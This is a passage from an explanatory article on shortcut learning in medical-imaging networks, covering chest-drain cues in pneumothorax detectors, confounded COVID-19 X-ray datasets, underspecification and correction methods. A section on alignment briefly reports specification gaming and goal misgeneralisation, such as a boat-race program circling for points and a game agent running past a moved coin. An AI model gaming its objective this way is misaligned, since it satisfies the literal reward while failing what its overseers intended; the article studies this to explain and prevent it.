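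Puli and colleagues demonstrate this with examples made of 300 numbers each. One number was the label, another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the remaining 298 were noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. It got all of them right, then scored below 40% on a test in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, and using only the number that was the label would have scored 100%. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not help.

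The model had learned the shortcut for the examples where it worked and memorised noise for the rest. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it didn't. The training loss was around one billionth, so nobody would have suspected a problem from it.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margins can't fully explain why networks rely on shortcuts. They analysed linear networks trained with squared error, which penalises scores that overshoot the label and so does not favour ever-larger margins, and found that the shortcut still dominated. In their account, examples that share the shortcut form a large cluster, the network learns the direction of that cluster fastest, and the direction keeps more influence after training. This lasting influence depends on how much the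 examples within a cluster vary. That may explain an apparent conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who proved that linear networks have no bias towards available cues, but assumed that the examples vary very little.

The analysis covers only linear networks, but Lim and colleagues also tested a standard image network on Waterbirds and on the celebrity photographs. They used the network's mistakes to infer which labelling it had in effect learned, then measured how easily it could learn that shortcut labelling and the true one. In both datasets, the shortcut labelling was easier to learn but less accurate.

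These explanations overlap, and the experiments used digits, birds, celebrities and invented numbers, so it is hard to say how much each explanation contributes in a real detector. The experiments do show that a network may keep using a shortcut even after the shortcut's statistical advantage is removed. They are also evidence against the idea that networks reliably ignore easy cues when they could learn a better one.

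### Equal scores, different rules

Training data do not always determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this *underspecification* in a 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on an internal test but behave differently elsewhere. The only difference in how the models were trained may be the random numbers that set their starting values. In one of the paper's examples, networks graded eye disease from photographs of the retina. Their scores were nearly identical on the internal test but differed much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training.

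*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers trained networks to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and altered some of the scans with a faint image filter that matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training scans. Five networks, trained in the ordinary way on overlapping parts of the data, had an average AUC of 0.99 on the standard test scans, with a standard deviation of 0.01. On scans where the filter pointed to the wrong diagnosis 95% of the time, the average was 0.74 and the standard deviation 0.15. The standard test scores were too similar for a hospital to tell which of the five would do best when the filter was misleading.

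More careful selection during training doesn't solve this either. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.) CheXNet's developers kept the version with the lowest validation loss. This is sensible, but it would not have ruled out a network that used the hospital's processing traces.

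The network that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals is not quite a case of underspecification, because the data favoured a rule that used the hospital. A network that ignored the hospital would have had a higher loss and a lower internal score, so a developer who trained many networks and kept the best would have selected for the shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues cover both situations by sorting the rules a network might learn according to the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training images. Others also work on new images of the same kind, and a smaller number still work when conditions change. In their scheme, a shortcut is a rule that passes the standard test but fails under changed conditions. A predictive cue that isn't a finding is therefore not always a shortcut. The word PORTABLE, for example, may predict pneumonia at other hospitals too, so it could pass both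 tests.

### How far "any" holds

Networks can use only the signals they can extract, and a weak or rare cue may have little effect, so the claim that training rewards any predictive signal is too strong if taken literally. It is more useful to ask how weak a cue has to be before it stops affecting what the network learns.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, using films from patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. They blurred each film very slightly, at one of two strengths. The strength matched the diagnosis of heart failure perfectly in the training data but was unrelated to it in the test data. They also varied the pair of strengths to make the blur harder or easier to detect. A network trained without the link between blur and diagnosis had an AUC of 0.82 for heart failure.

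| AUC for telling the two blurs apart | AUC for heart failure, network first trained on other chest X-rays | AUC for heart failure, network first trained on everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 (hard) | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 0.85 (moderate) | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 0.98 (easy) | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The hard-to-detect blur apparently did a lot of harm to a network that started from everyday photographs, as CheXNet did, but no visible harm to one that had already learned from hundreds of thousands of chest films. A separate significance test in the paper found no reliable harm from the hard blur, so the 0.62 needs some caution. If the pattern is right, there is no fixed level at which a cue becomes too faint to matter, because that level depends on how easily the network can learn to recognize the disease itself.

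The same researchers also linked diagnoses to facts about the patients in the training data. They trained a network on films from a large Boston collection in which the patient's sex matched the pneumonia label exactly. On films without that link, its AUC for pneumonia was 0.53, compared with 0.78 for a network trained without the link. Marital status was much harder to read from a film (an AUC of 0.65, probably by way of age), but linking it to pneumonia still did significant harm. Linking pacemakers to heart failure did no significant harm, even though pacemakers are easy to see. This is weak evidence, because only about 9% of the Michigan patients had one.

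In real data, a signal seldom matches the label perfectly. Müller and Berens trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs, using Stanford films in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. The network had an AUC of 0.79 on films without this link and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on films where they had reversed it. When they rebalanced the training data to remove the link, the AUCs rose to 0.88 and 0.84. The shortcut had therefore lowered the AUC even on films where sex didn't predict the diagnosis, presumably because the network had learned less about the fluid.

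They also varied how closely the shortcut matched the label. With handwritten digits, where the shortcut was line thickness, methods for removing shortcuts didn't help substantially until the match reached about 85%. At 95% they typically raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.10, and at 98% the best of them raised it by 0.25 to 0.30. With the chest films, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. These gains measure only indirectly how much the ordinary network relied on the shortcut, but they suggest that a level of correlation that is safe in one dataset may be harmful in another.

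Training settings also matter. Puli and colleagues varied only the size of the adjustment steps and the penalty on large weights, and accuracy on the group of celebrity photographs that the network classified least accurately changed by more than 20 percentage points. A more defensible claim is that training rewards a signal according to how much it lowers the loss and how easily the network can extract it compared with the alternatives, whether or not the signal has any medical meaning.

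### Wrong objective or wrong lesson

Researchers in AI alignment study how to make AI systems do what people intend. They use the term *specification gaming* for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended result, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues defined it in a 2020 DeepMind article of that name. It results from a flaw in the objective. In a well-known example, a program that was supposed to win a boat race scored more points by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly.

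A pneumonia detector would do something similar if its labels were wrong in a predictable way. This could happen with the Mount Sinai labels, which counted possible pneumonia as positive. A network could learn which films lead radiologists to hedge, and so predict the labels very well while often being wrong about the disease. Adding more hospitals with the same labelling rule would not help, since the loss would still measure only how well the network predicted the labels.

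In *goal misgeneralisation*, a trained program remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran skilfully past it to the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the objective is correct, because a different goal can earn the same reward throughout training.

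One of the Michigan networks comes close to this, although "goal" applies only loosely to a program that outputs one number and takes no actions. Jabbour and colleagues trained it to detect heart failure on films in which the diagnosis matched the patient's sex. The labels came from clinicians who had reviewed each patient's chart as well as the films. On test films without this link, the network's "heart failure" score identified the patient's sex (AUC 0.92) much better than it identified heart failure (AUC 0.59).

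A shortcut can play a part in either problem. A pneumonia detector that relies on which hospital a film came from is harder to classify. If the objective is to predict the labels on the pooled training films, the network met it, and the fault lies with the people who chose that objective but wanted something else. If the objective is to recognise pneumonia wherever the film comes from, the network learned a different rule that happened to work in training. The two faults call for different checks. Testing on films from a hospital where sex and heart failure are unrelated would immediately reveal the Michigan network's fault, but it would not reveal that a detector had learned to predict hedging if the new hospital's labels also came from hedged reports.

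## The collapsed-lung detector that looked for chest drains

CheXNet learned to detect 14 conditions in the NIH films, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In 2020, researchers in Adelaide and at Stanford showed that a copy of CheXNet recognised pneumothorax much better in patients already treated for it. The model was using the chest drain, a treatment tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, as a shortcut.

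### Air around the lung

In pneumothorax, air gets into the narrow space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung shrinks away from the wall. It can happen spontaneously or follow an injury, a medical procedure or an infection. Without treatment, some forms end in respiratory failure and circulatory collapse, according to the review *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. On an X-ray, the only sign may be a thin line at the edge of the lung, with plain black beyond it.

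Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube passed between the ribs to let the air out. They normally take more X-rays while the drain is in place to check the tube and see whether the lung is expanding again. If some air remains, the radiologist's report will still mention pneumothorax, and the labelling software will mark the film as positive. One collapsed lung can therefore produce a single positive film from before the drain goes in and several from afterwards.

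### Two very different scores

For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues used a public copy of CheXNet that John Zech had built. Oakden-Rayner looked through the films it got wrong and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, then went through the test films to record which pneumothorax patients had a drain.

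| Pneumothorax films | AUC | Share caught if the network also flags half the films without pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

Even when set to raise a false alarm on half the films, the network missed 15% of the untreated cases but only 1% of the treated ones.

Untreated patients are the ones who need a detector. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, point out that treatment depends on someone reading the film in time, but films can wait in long worklists. They wanted a network to move urgent films up the list. If a hospital used the CheXNet copy for this, patients with drains would tend to move to the front, although the doctors who inserted the drains already know about the collapsed lung. A patient whose pneumothorax nobody had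 noticed would be more likely to stay in the queue. The overall AUC of 0.87 does not show this problem, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worry that a regulator could approve a detector based on such a figure.

They put the share of pneumothorax films with a drain at 80%, which is hard to reconcile with their AUCs. If the films with and without drains were compared with the same set of other films, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, which is about 0.91 at an 80% share. A share of around 60% fits the reported AUCs better. The drain labels in a later study of NIH films, *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), give a share of 63%. Most of the pneumothorax films show treated patients whether the share is 80% or closer to 60%.

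The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 probably isn't all due to the shortcut, because small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle and radiologists often miss them too. An experiment in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) separates the two explanations. The researchers trained a network of CheXNet's design on Stanford films in which 75% of the pneumothorax patients and 25% of the others had a drain. They had it rank pneumothorax films without a drain against films with a drain but no pneumothorax, and its AUC was 0.23. If untreated cases were only hard to see, the AUC would fall towards 0.5 but not below it, so the network was scoring the drain above the disease. The ranking test had only 50 films, and the researchers had kept only films on which a drain-detecting program was confident, so the cue may have been unusually clear.

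### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for a dataset with unlabelled subgroups on which a model may perform very differently. The model's average performance mostly reflects the larger subgroups, so it can look good even when the model fails on a small one. They also cite a rule of thumb in medicine that serious disease is less common than mild disease, so the small subgroup would quite likely be the important one.

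A network can do badly on a subgroup because it learned a shortcut, but also because the subgroup is rare, poorly labelled or hard to see. One network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. In an experiment with everyday pictures, removing three quarters of the dolphins from the training data lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on marine mammals as a whole and by 14 on dolphins.

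The remedy is a *subgroup test*, which measures performance separately on cases with and without the suspected shortcut. It is hard to know which subgroups to test. Experts can list them in advance and label the test films, but they will miss any they don't think of. An auditor can look for patterns in the errors, as Oakden-Rayner did, but may overlook them. A program can also sort films into clusters by the network's internal features and compare the clusters' error rates. This worked well on the pneumothorax films, where 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% of the low-error cluster. But on a set of bone X-rays, it failed to pick out degenerative joint disease, for which the network's AUC was only 0.76.

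Hospitals and researchers usually divide their test data into subgroups using whatever the records contain. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects that this misses any subgroup that nobody recorded. Drains are an example, since the NIH collection has no label for them. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) had to train a separate drain detector before it could study the drain shortcut. The detector was 97.1% accurate on films that people had labelled, but nobody checked its labels on the rest.

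Hidden stratification is not inevitable. Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial detector in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021) and found no subgroup in which it did meaningfully worse than on the whole test set. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest.

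### The same shortcut at another hospital

Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with chest drains, which look much the same across hospitals. This shortcut can therefore still work in an external test, unlike the style of a side marker. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 24,000 Stanford films and tested them on films from both Stanford and the NIH. In every test, the comparison group was 300 films with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain.

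| The 300 pneumothorax films | AUC at Stanford | AUC at the NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The gap in score between treated and untreated patients was 0.08 at Stanford and almost twice that at the NIH. An external test on the mixed group would have shown a drop, but not its source. An external test on treated patients alone would have given 0.811, almost the same as the mixed score at Stanford, and the network would have seemed to transfer perfectly. Testing treated and untreated patients separately would have exposed the problem at either hospital.

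The test sets were small, and the NIH scores varied by about 0.03 between training runs. Two data science students with no medical background labelled the Stanford drains, and Oakden-Rayner supplied the NIH labels. The gap was in the same direction in both sets and at every training set size the researchers tried.

### Looking for the drain inside MedCLIP

MedCLIP is a *vision-language model* trained on chest X-rays and the text of reports. Pedersen and colleagues wanted to know how deep in its image network a shortcut first appears. Early stages of such a network tend to respond to fine texture and later ones to larger shapes. They left the network unchanged and attached a small classifier, called a probe, to each of its 16 blocks, plus one at the end. They trained the probes to detect pneumothorax on NIH films and measured each probe's confidence, or how far its predicted probability was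 from 0.5.

The method comes from Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. They added artificial shortcuts to Stanford films and found that noise across the whole image raised confidence in the earliest layers, while a small square raised it only in later ones. A drain resembles the square, so Pedersen and colleagues expected confidence to rise late. As they expected, it stayed low until block 13, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for films with pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among films without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain.

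The late rise is weak evidence of a shortcut, because pneumothorax films without a drain showed it too, and the probes may have been detecting the collapsed lung. On Spanish films, confidence jumped as early as block 3, which could come from differences between two makes of scanner. But only four of the pneumothorax films in that test came from one of the manufacturers, and that manufacturer's images also had a letter R in the corner. The researchers say they cannot tell which kind of shortcut it was.

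The last probe had an AUC of 0.840 on NIH films with drains and 0.812 on those without. This difference of 0.028 is far smaller than the 0.17 of 2020, but the two are probably not comparable. In 2020, the treated cases were compared with films that presumably mostly had no drain, so the drain helped to tell them apart. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have split the films without pneumothorax by drain as well. The overall AUC of 0.839 also suggests that they did, since it would have been about 0.830 if both groups had shared one set of comparison films. With that split, the drain cannot help to rank the films in the drain group, because they all have one, however much the model relies on it.

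The drain labels are also unreliable. People labelled drains in the films with pneumothorax, but a program labelled the rest. The researchers looked at five images and found drains in three that the program had marked as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate. The program also marked drains in 46% of the test films without pneumothorax, which seems far too high, so it probably erred in both directions. A subgroup test based on such labels can make a gap look smaller than it is, because each group contains films that belong in the other.

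### Hiding the X-ray view from the score

Once developers know about a shortcut, they can try to train a network not to use it. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, tried this with the direction in which X-rays pass through the patient, which is usually front to back on portable machines and back to front on fixed ones. Front-to-back films normally come from sicker patients, but in the Stanford training data only 2.1% of them had the pneumonia label, compared with 3.9% of the others. A network that learned this pattern could easily make errors at another hospital.

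The researchers added a second, much smaller network, the adversary, which received only the detector's pneumonia score and had to guess the view from it. The detector's loss became

loss = pneumonia loss − adversary's loss

The detector could therefore lower its loss either by predicting the label better or by making the view harder for the adversary to predict. The researchers trained the two networks alternately until the adversary predicted the view no better than chance. They compared this method with ordinary training and three simpler remedies.

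| Training method | AUC on Stanford films | AUC on Boston films |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View given as an extra input, then set to its average for testing | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Films deleted until pneumonia was equally common in both views | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Films resampled to remove the link | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial training raised the external AUC by 0.036 and lowered the internal AUC by 0.044. A developer choosing between the networks by internal AUC would have rejected the one that performed better on external data. The method requires a record of the view for every training film, and it removes only the dependence that the developers thought to target.

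An adversary can also check whether a finished detector's score varies with a cue, which is closer to what matters than whether the film contains the cue. Networks trained to identify the view and the patient's sex from a film could do so almost perfectly, but the adversary could guess only the view from an ordinary detector's pneumonia score. Sex would not have helped to predict pneumonia, which was about equally common in men and women in these data. A link between score and view could still be legitimate if patients filmed in one view really are sicker.

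### Rebalancing and disentanglement

Deleting films worked badly for Janizek and colleagues, perhaps because they had to discard 35% of their training data to remove a fairly weak link. Rebalancing worked much better in Müller and Berens's experiment on fluid around the lungs, where the shortcut was the patient's sex. They kept all the films and repeated those with rare combinations of sex and diagnosis.

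Their benchmark mainly concerned *feature disentanglement*, which splits a network's internal representation of the image into two parts. One part is trained to predict the disease and the other to predict the confounder, here the patient's sex, while the loss penalizes statistical dependence between the parts. On films where the link between sex and diagnosis was reversed, the results depended heavily on how the penalty measured that dependence.

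| Training method | AUC with the link reversed | Sex guessed correctly from the disease part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 69% |
| Disentanglement by distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% |
| The same, with rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% |
| Disentanglement by mutual information | 0.85 | 52% |

(The adversarial network has a single representation, so its last figure refers to the whole of it.)

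On the chest X-rays, the best disentanglement methods removed nearly all the information about sex from the disease part of the representation, but their AUC was only 0.01 higher than with plain rebalancing, well within the variation between runs. Disentanglement helped more on the retinal scans with an artificial filter, where adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98.

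All these methods need a label for the confounder on each training film. Hospitals record a patient's sex, but often not whether a drain is visible. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the same criticism of all methods that protect the worst-performing group, since they assume that each film's group is known. Delzer and Bender compared several correction methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. The validation images used to choose each method's settings contained so few of the rare combinations that the choice was unreliable. The most consistent method in their comparison did not need group labels. It generates versions of the training images altered to change the network's answer, and adds them to the training data to break the link with the shortcut.

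### A teacher trained on clean films

Boland and colleagues tried to avoid having to label the shortcut throughout the data. They set aside 20% of the films, all free of the shortcut, and trained a "teacher" network on them. A "student" network then learned from the remaining films, which contained the shortcut. Its loss had one term for predicting the label and another for matching the teacher's probabilities, both at the final output and at probes in the intermediate layers. Matching the intermediate layers matters because networks learn some shortcuts in their early layers.

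They tested this on pneumothorax by adding artificial shortcuts to the films and comparing the share of cases caught when the shortcut matched the diagnosis with the share caught when it didn't. When a square in a fixed position matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training films, the difference was 91 percentage points after ordinary training and 9 with the teacher. When the shortcut was noise spread over the image, the teacher reduced the difference from 94 points to 37. A network trained only on clean films had a difference of 2 points for the square and 13 for the noise. Two established methods for protecting the worst-performing group did no better than ordinary training, although the researchers had not tuned them for these data.

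When the noise matched the diagnosis only 75% of the time, the teacher made little difference (45 points without it, 36 with it). The shortcuts were also artificial, so the clean films were certain to be free of them. With real drains, someone would have to pick out the clean films, which requires knowing what to exclude. The student could then learn from the other films without anyone labelling their drains.

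Another approach is to show the network where the disease is. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a system that learned both from ordinary labels and from outlines of the collapsed lung's edge. With this method, nobody has to list the shortcuts, but people have to draw the outlines.

### An AI agent that looks for suspect features

In November 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire had an AI agent do the search (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026). They used 1,152 Stanford chest X-rays, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither, so the drain perfectly predicted the pneumothorax. They trained a simple classifier to detect pneumothorax from the output of an existing X-ray network, which they left unchanged.

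The researchers broke the network's output down into 12,288 features, many of which responded to something recognisable in the image, and kept the 120 that best separated films with and without pneumothorax. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rated how likely each feature was to be a shortcut. In one version, the model looked specifically for tubes and drains. In another, it was told only to look for anything that was not evidence of pneumothorax, and it picked out drains as well as heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. The researchers used the suspect features to identify shortcut directions in the network's output, and added a penalty to the loss whenever the classifier's answer depended on those directions.

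Each classifier's score was its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of pneumothorax and chest drain it classified least accurately. Ordinary training gave 33.3%, and training on balanced films gave 56.0%. With the agent's features, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result, even though the training labels gave no way to distinguish the disease from its treatment.

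That is impressive as a way of finding shortcuts, but less so as a pneumothorax detector. Random guessing would score about 50%, and with 25 test films in each combination, a single film changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. The method also depended on drain labels. The agent did not see them, but the researchers had used them to balance both the 600 films from which they calculated the shortcut directions and the validation films on which they chose the settings. A hospital that did not know drains were a shortcut could not have balanced either set this way.

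### Correcting the scores afterwards

The network with the AUC of 0.23 still detected some signs of the disease. In Kina and Petersen's training films, the presence of a drain multiplied the odds of pneumothorax by about 3, and its absence divided them by about 3. If two films show identical lungs but only one shows a drain, a network that follows these statistics gives the film with the drain odds about 9 times as high. Kina and Petersen removed this difference without retraining the network by recalibrating its scores separately for films with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups.

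The correction raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on films where the presence or absence of a drain suggested the wrong diagnosis. On films where it suggested the right one, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, because the earlier score had depended so much on the drain. An AUC of 0.73 is mediocre, but it is about equal for both groups, and retraining the network's last layer on balanced data gave a lower AUC on the misleading films. The correction requires drain labels on the validation films, and a person or another program must check each new X-ray for a drain before the detector reads it.

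## COVID-19 detectors and how their shortcuts were found

In the first months of the pandemic, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and some reported near-perfect scores. Few groups had X-rays of patients with and without the disease from the same hospitals, so most combined positive X-rays from one source with negative X-rays from another. A network could therefore get almost every answer right by recognising the source.

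### Positive films from one place, negative films from another

The positive X-rays often came from a GitHub collection, whose curators had copied them from the figures of scientific papers and from other websites. The negative X-rays came from older collections, such as the NIH's. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) calls this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the two sources also separates positive X-rays from negative ones. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system trained this way can "just learn to recognize datasets". When each diagnosis has its own source, a rule based only on the source has an AUC of 1.0, higher than in the 2018 pneumonia study.

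Some of the differences between COVID-19 films and comparison films were crude. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed the literature up to October 2020. In the preprint of their review, 16 of the 61 studies had used pneumonia films from children aged one to five as the comparison group. A network could do well on such data by telling children from adults. The preprint also describes "Frankenstein datasets", which were assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. One group claimed to have tested their network on external data, unaware that the collection contained their training films. Another group cut the lungs out of the films, and a program could still identify which collection a film came from, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.9997, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC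 of 0.68.

The published review started from 2,212 studies, examined 62 in detail, and concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. This conclusion was about the evidence for the models, most of which had never been tested at a new hospital. In the preprint's count, 47 of the 61 studies had tested their models only internally. Roberts and colleagues also excluded several papers in leading journals because the methods were too poorly documented to reproduce.

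The detectors probably harmed few patients. ITN, a medical imaging magazine, reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Swapping the test films

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks of CheXNet's design on two datasets. The first followed the common recipe, with NIH films and the GitHub collection. They expected the second to be fairer, because all its films came from the Valencia region of Spain and a shared research team had published them. However, the negative films came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods. The researchers tested each network on new films from its own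 dataset and on films from the other one. DeGrave and colleagues report these results:

| | NIH and GitHub | Valencia |
|---|---|---|
| Films without COVID-19 | 112,216 | 96,270 |
| Films with COVID-19 | 312 | 1,596 |
| AUC of a network trained on these films, internal test | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUC of the same network on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Using films from a single region had not helped.

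The direction of the X-rays may explain part of the drop. In the Valencia data, 58% of the positive films were front-to-back, compared with 5% of the negative ones, so a program that used only this direction to classify films would have an AUC of about 0.77. The link was reversed in the other dataset, where 26% of the GitHub films and 40% of the NIH films were front-to-back. A network that learned either pattern would do worse on the other dataset.

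The researchers also considered explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler models showed a similar gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The labels might also have meant different things. Films that doctors choose for publication tend to show visible disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a clear X-ray. But when the researchers counted a Valencia film as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19, the external AUC rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

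CT detectors had the same problem. *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021) describes networks with AUCs between 0.83 and 0.99 on their own datasets and close to 0.5 on others.

Some detectors performed about as well at new hospitals as in their internal tests, but their scores were much lower than 0.99. The model in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) had an AUC of 0.82 in its internal test, which used X-rays from a later period, and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections. With one fixed cut-off, it detected between 45% and 52% of cases in each test. An AUC of about 0.8 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how much a chest X-ray can reveal about COVID-19.

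### What the heat maps highlighted

To identify the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues began with heat maps, also called saliency maps, which give each pixel a score for its influence on the prediction. Their method compares the film x with a COVID-negative training film x′. It blends one film gradually into the other and measures, at points along the way, how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's output:

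importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (change in output per unit change in pixel i)

The average is over many comparison films and many points along the blend. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the same pixel in the comparison films and the output is sensitive to it.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted side markers and arrows. The style of the side markers differed between the positive and negative films, and the arrows appeared only in the GitHub images. The maps also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19. In one positive film, the strongest signals were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

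*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports a similar pattern in three published detectors, which all had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but did far worse on X-rays from other sources. A clinical review of 500 heat maps found that they often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy shadowing across both lungs that is typical of COVID-19.

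### Redrawing a film with the opposite diagnosis

A *counterfactual image* shows how an X-ray would have to look for the detector's answer to change. To make these images, DeGrave and colleagues trained one network, G, to turn COVID-negative X-rays into COVID-positive ones and another, F, to do the reverse. Two more networks were trained to distinguish the altered X-rays from real ones, which pushed G and F to produce realistic images. The loss also penalised any difference between an original X-ray x and F(G(x)), the result of converting it with G and then back with F. This made G less likely to produce an image of a different patient.

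G made the lungs whiter on both sides, as a radiologist would expect, and F made them darker. The data therefore contained recognisable signs of the disease that a network could learn. But the redrawing networks also added or removed side markers and other annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders, which probably reflects how the patients were positioned.

The redrawing networks learned from the films without access to the COVID-19 detectors, so their changes showed how the two sources differed, but not which differences a detector used. To test whether the detectors used these differences, the researchers gave them the redrawn films, and the detectors reliably assigned the opposite diagnosis. DeGrave told Physics World that the detectors must have been using features that the redrawing had changed. That seems right, but the networks changed the lungs and the markers together,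 so the result doesn't show whether the detectors relied on signs of disease, shortcuts or both.

### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers then edited films by hand. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative film. The negative film's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. The positive film's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so its other features were evidently enough for a confident positive answer. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive film's probability as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative film's probability more.

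The researchers also moved the shoulders in a negative film up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive films. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%. These are single examples, and the network would still have classified this film as negative. But they are better evidence about cause than the heat maps or the redrawn films, because only one part of the image changed.

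Like the chest drain, the patient's sex could be a shortcut that also works in an external test. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise sex or the X-ray view on one dataset, and these networks achieved AUCs of at least 0.94 on the other. They conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of disease, because half of it disappeared in the external test and shortcuts could explain some of the rest. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts. The view is unlikely to have contributed, since its link with the diagnosis was reversed between the datasets.

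Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a detector on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks, called "detectives", that each respond to a single cue, such as image sharpness. If a detective's output separates the positive films from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method finds only the cues for which someone has built a detective. COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, contained shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals contained neither.

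### Can heat maps reveal a shortcut?

After these failures, many researchers recommended explanation methods as a safeguard. Roberts and colleagues called heat maps necessary for clinical adoption, and DeGrave and colleagues wanted explainable AI to be required before deployment. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, still credits COVID-19 systems with "excellent interpretability" because they can highlight lesions. Tests of explanation methods have been less encouraging.

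*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) checked whether six heat-map methods could reveal shortcuts planted in Stanford films. The researchers trained networks to detect an enlarged heart after adding a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive training films. They tested the methods only on films where adding the artefact reversed the network's answer, which showed that the network was using it. A good heat map would include the artefact among its top 10% of pixels, and would change when the artefact was removed.

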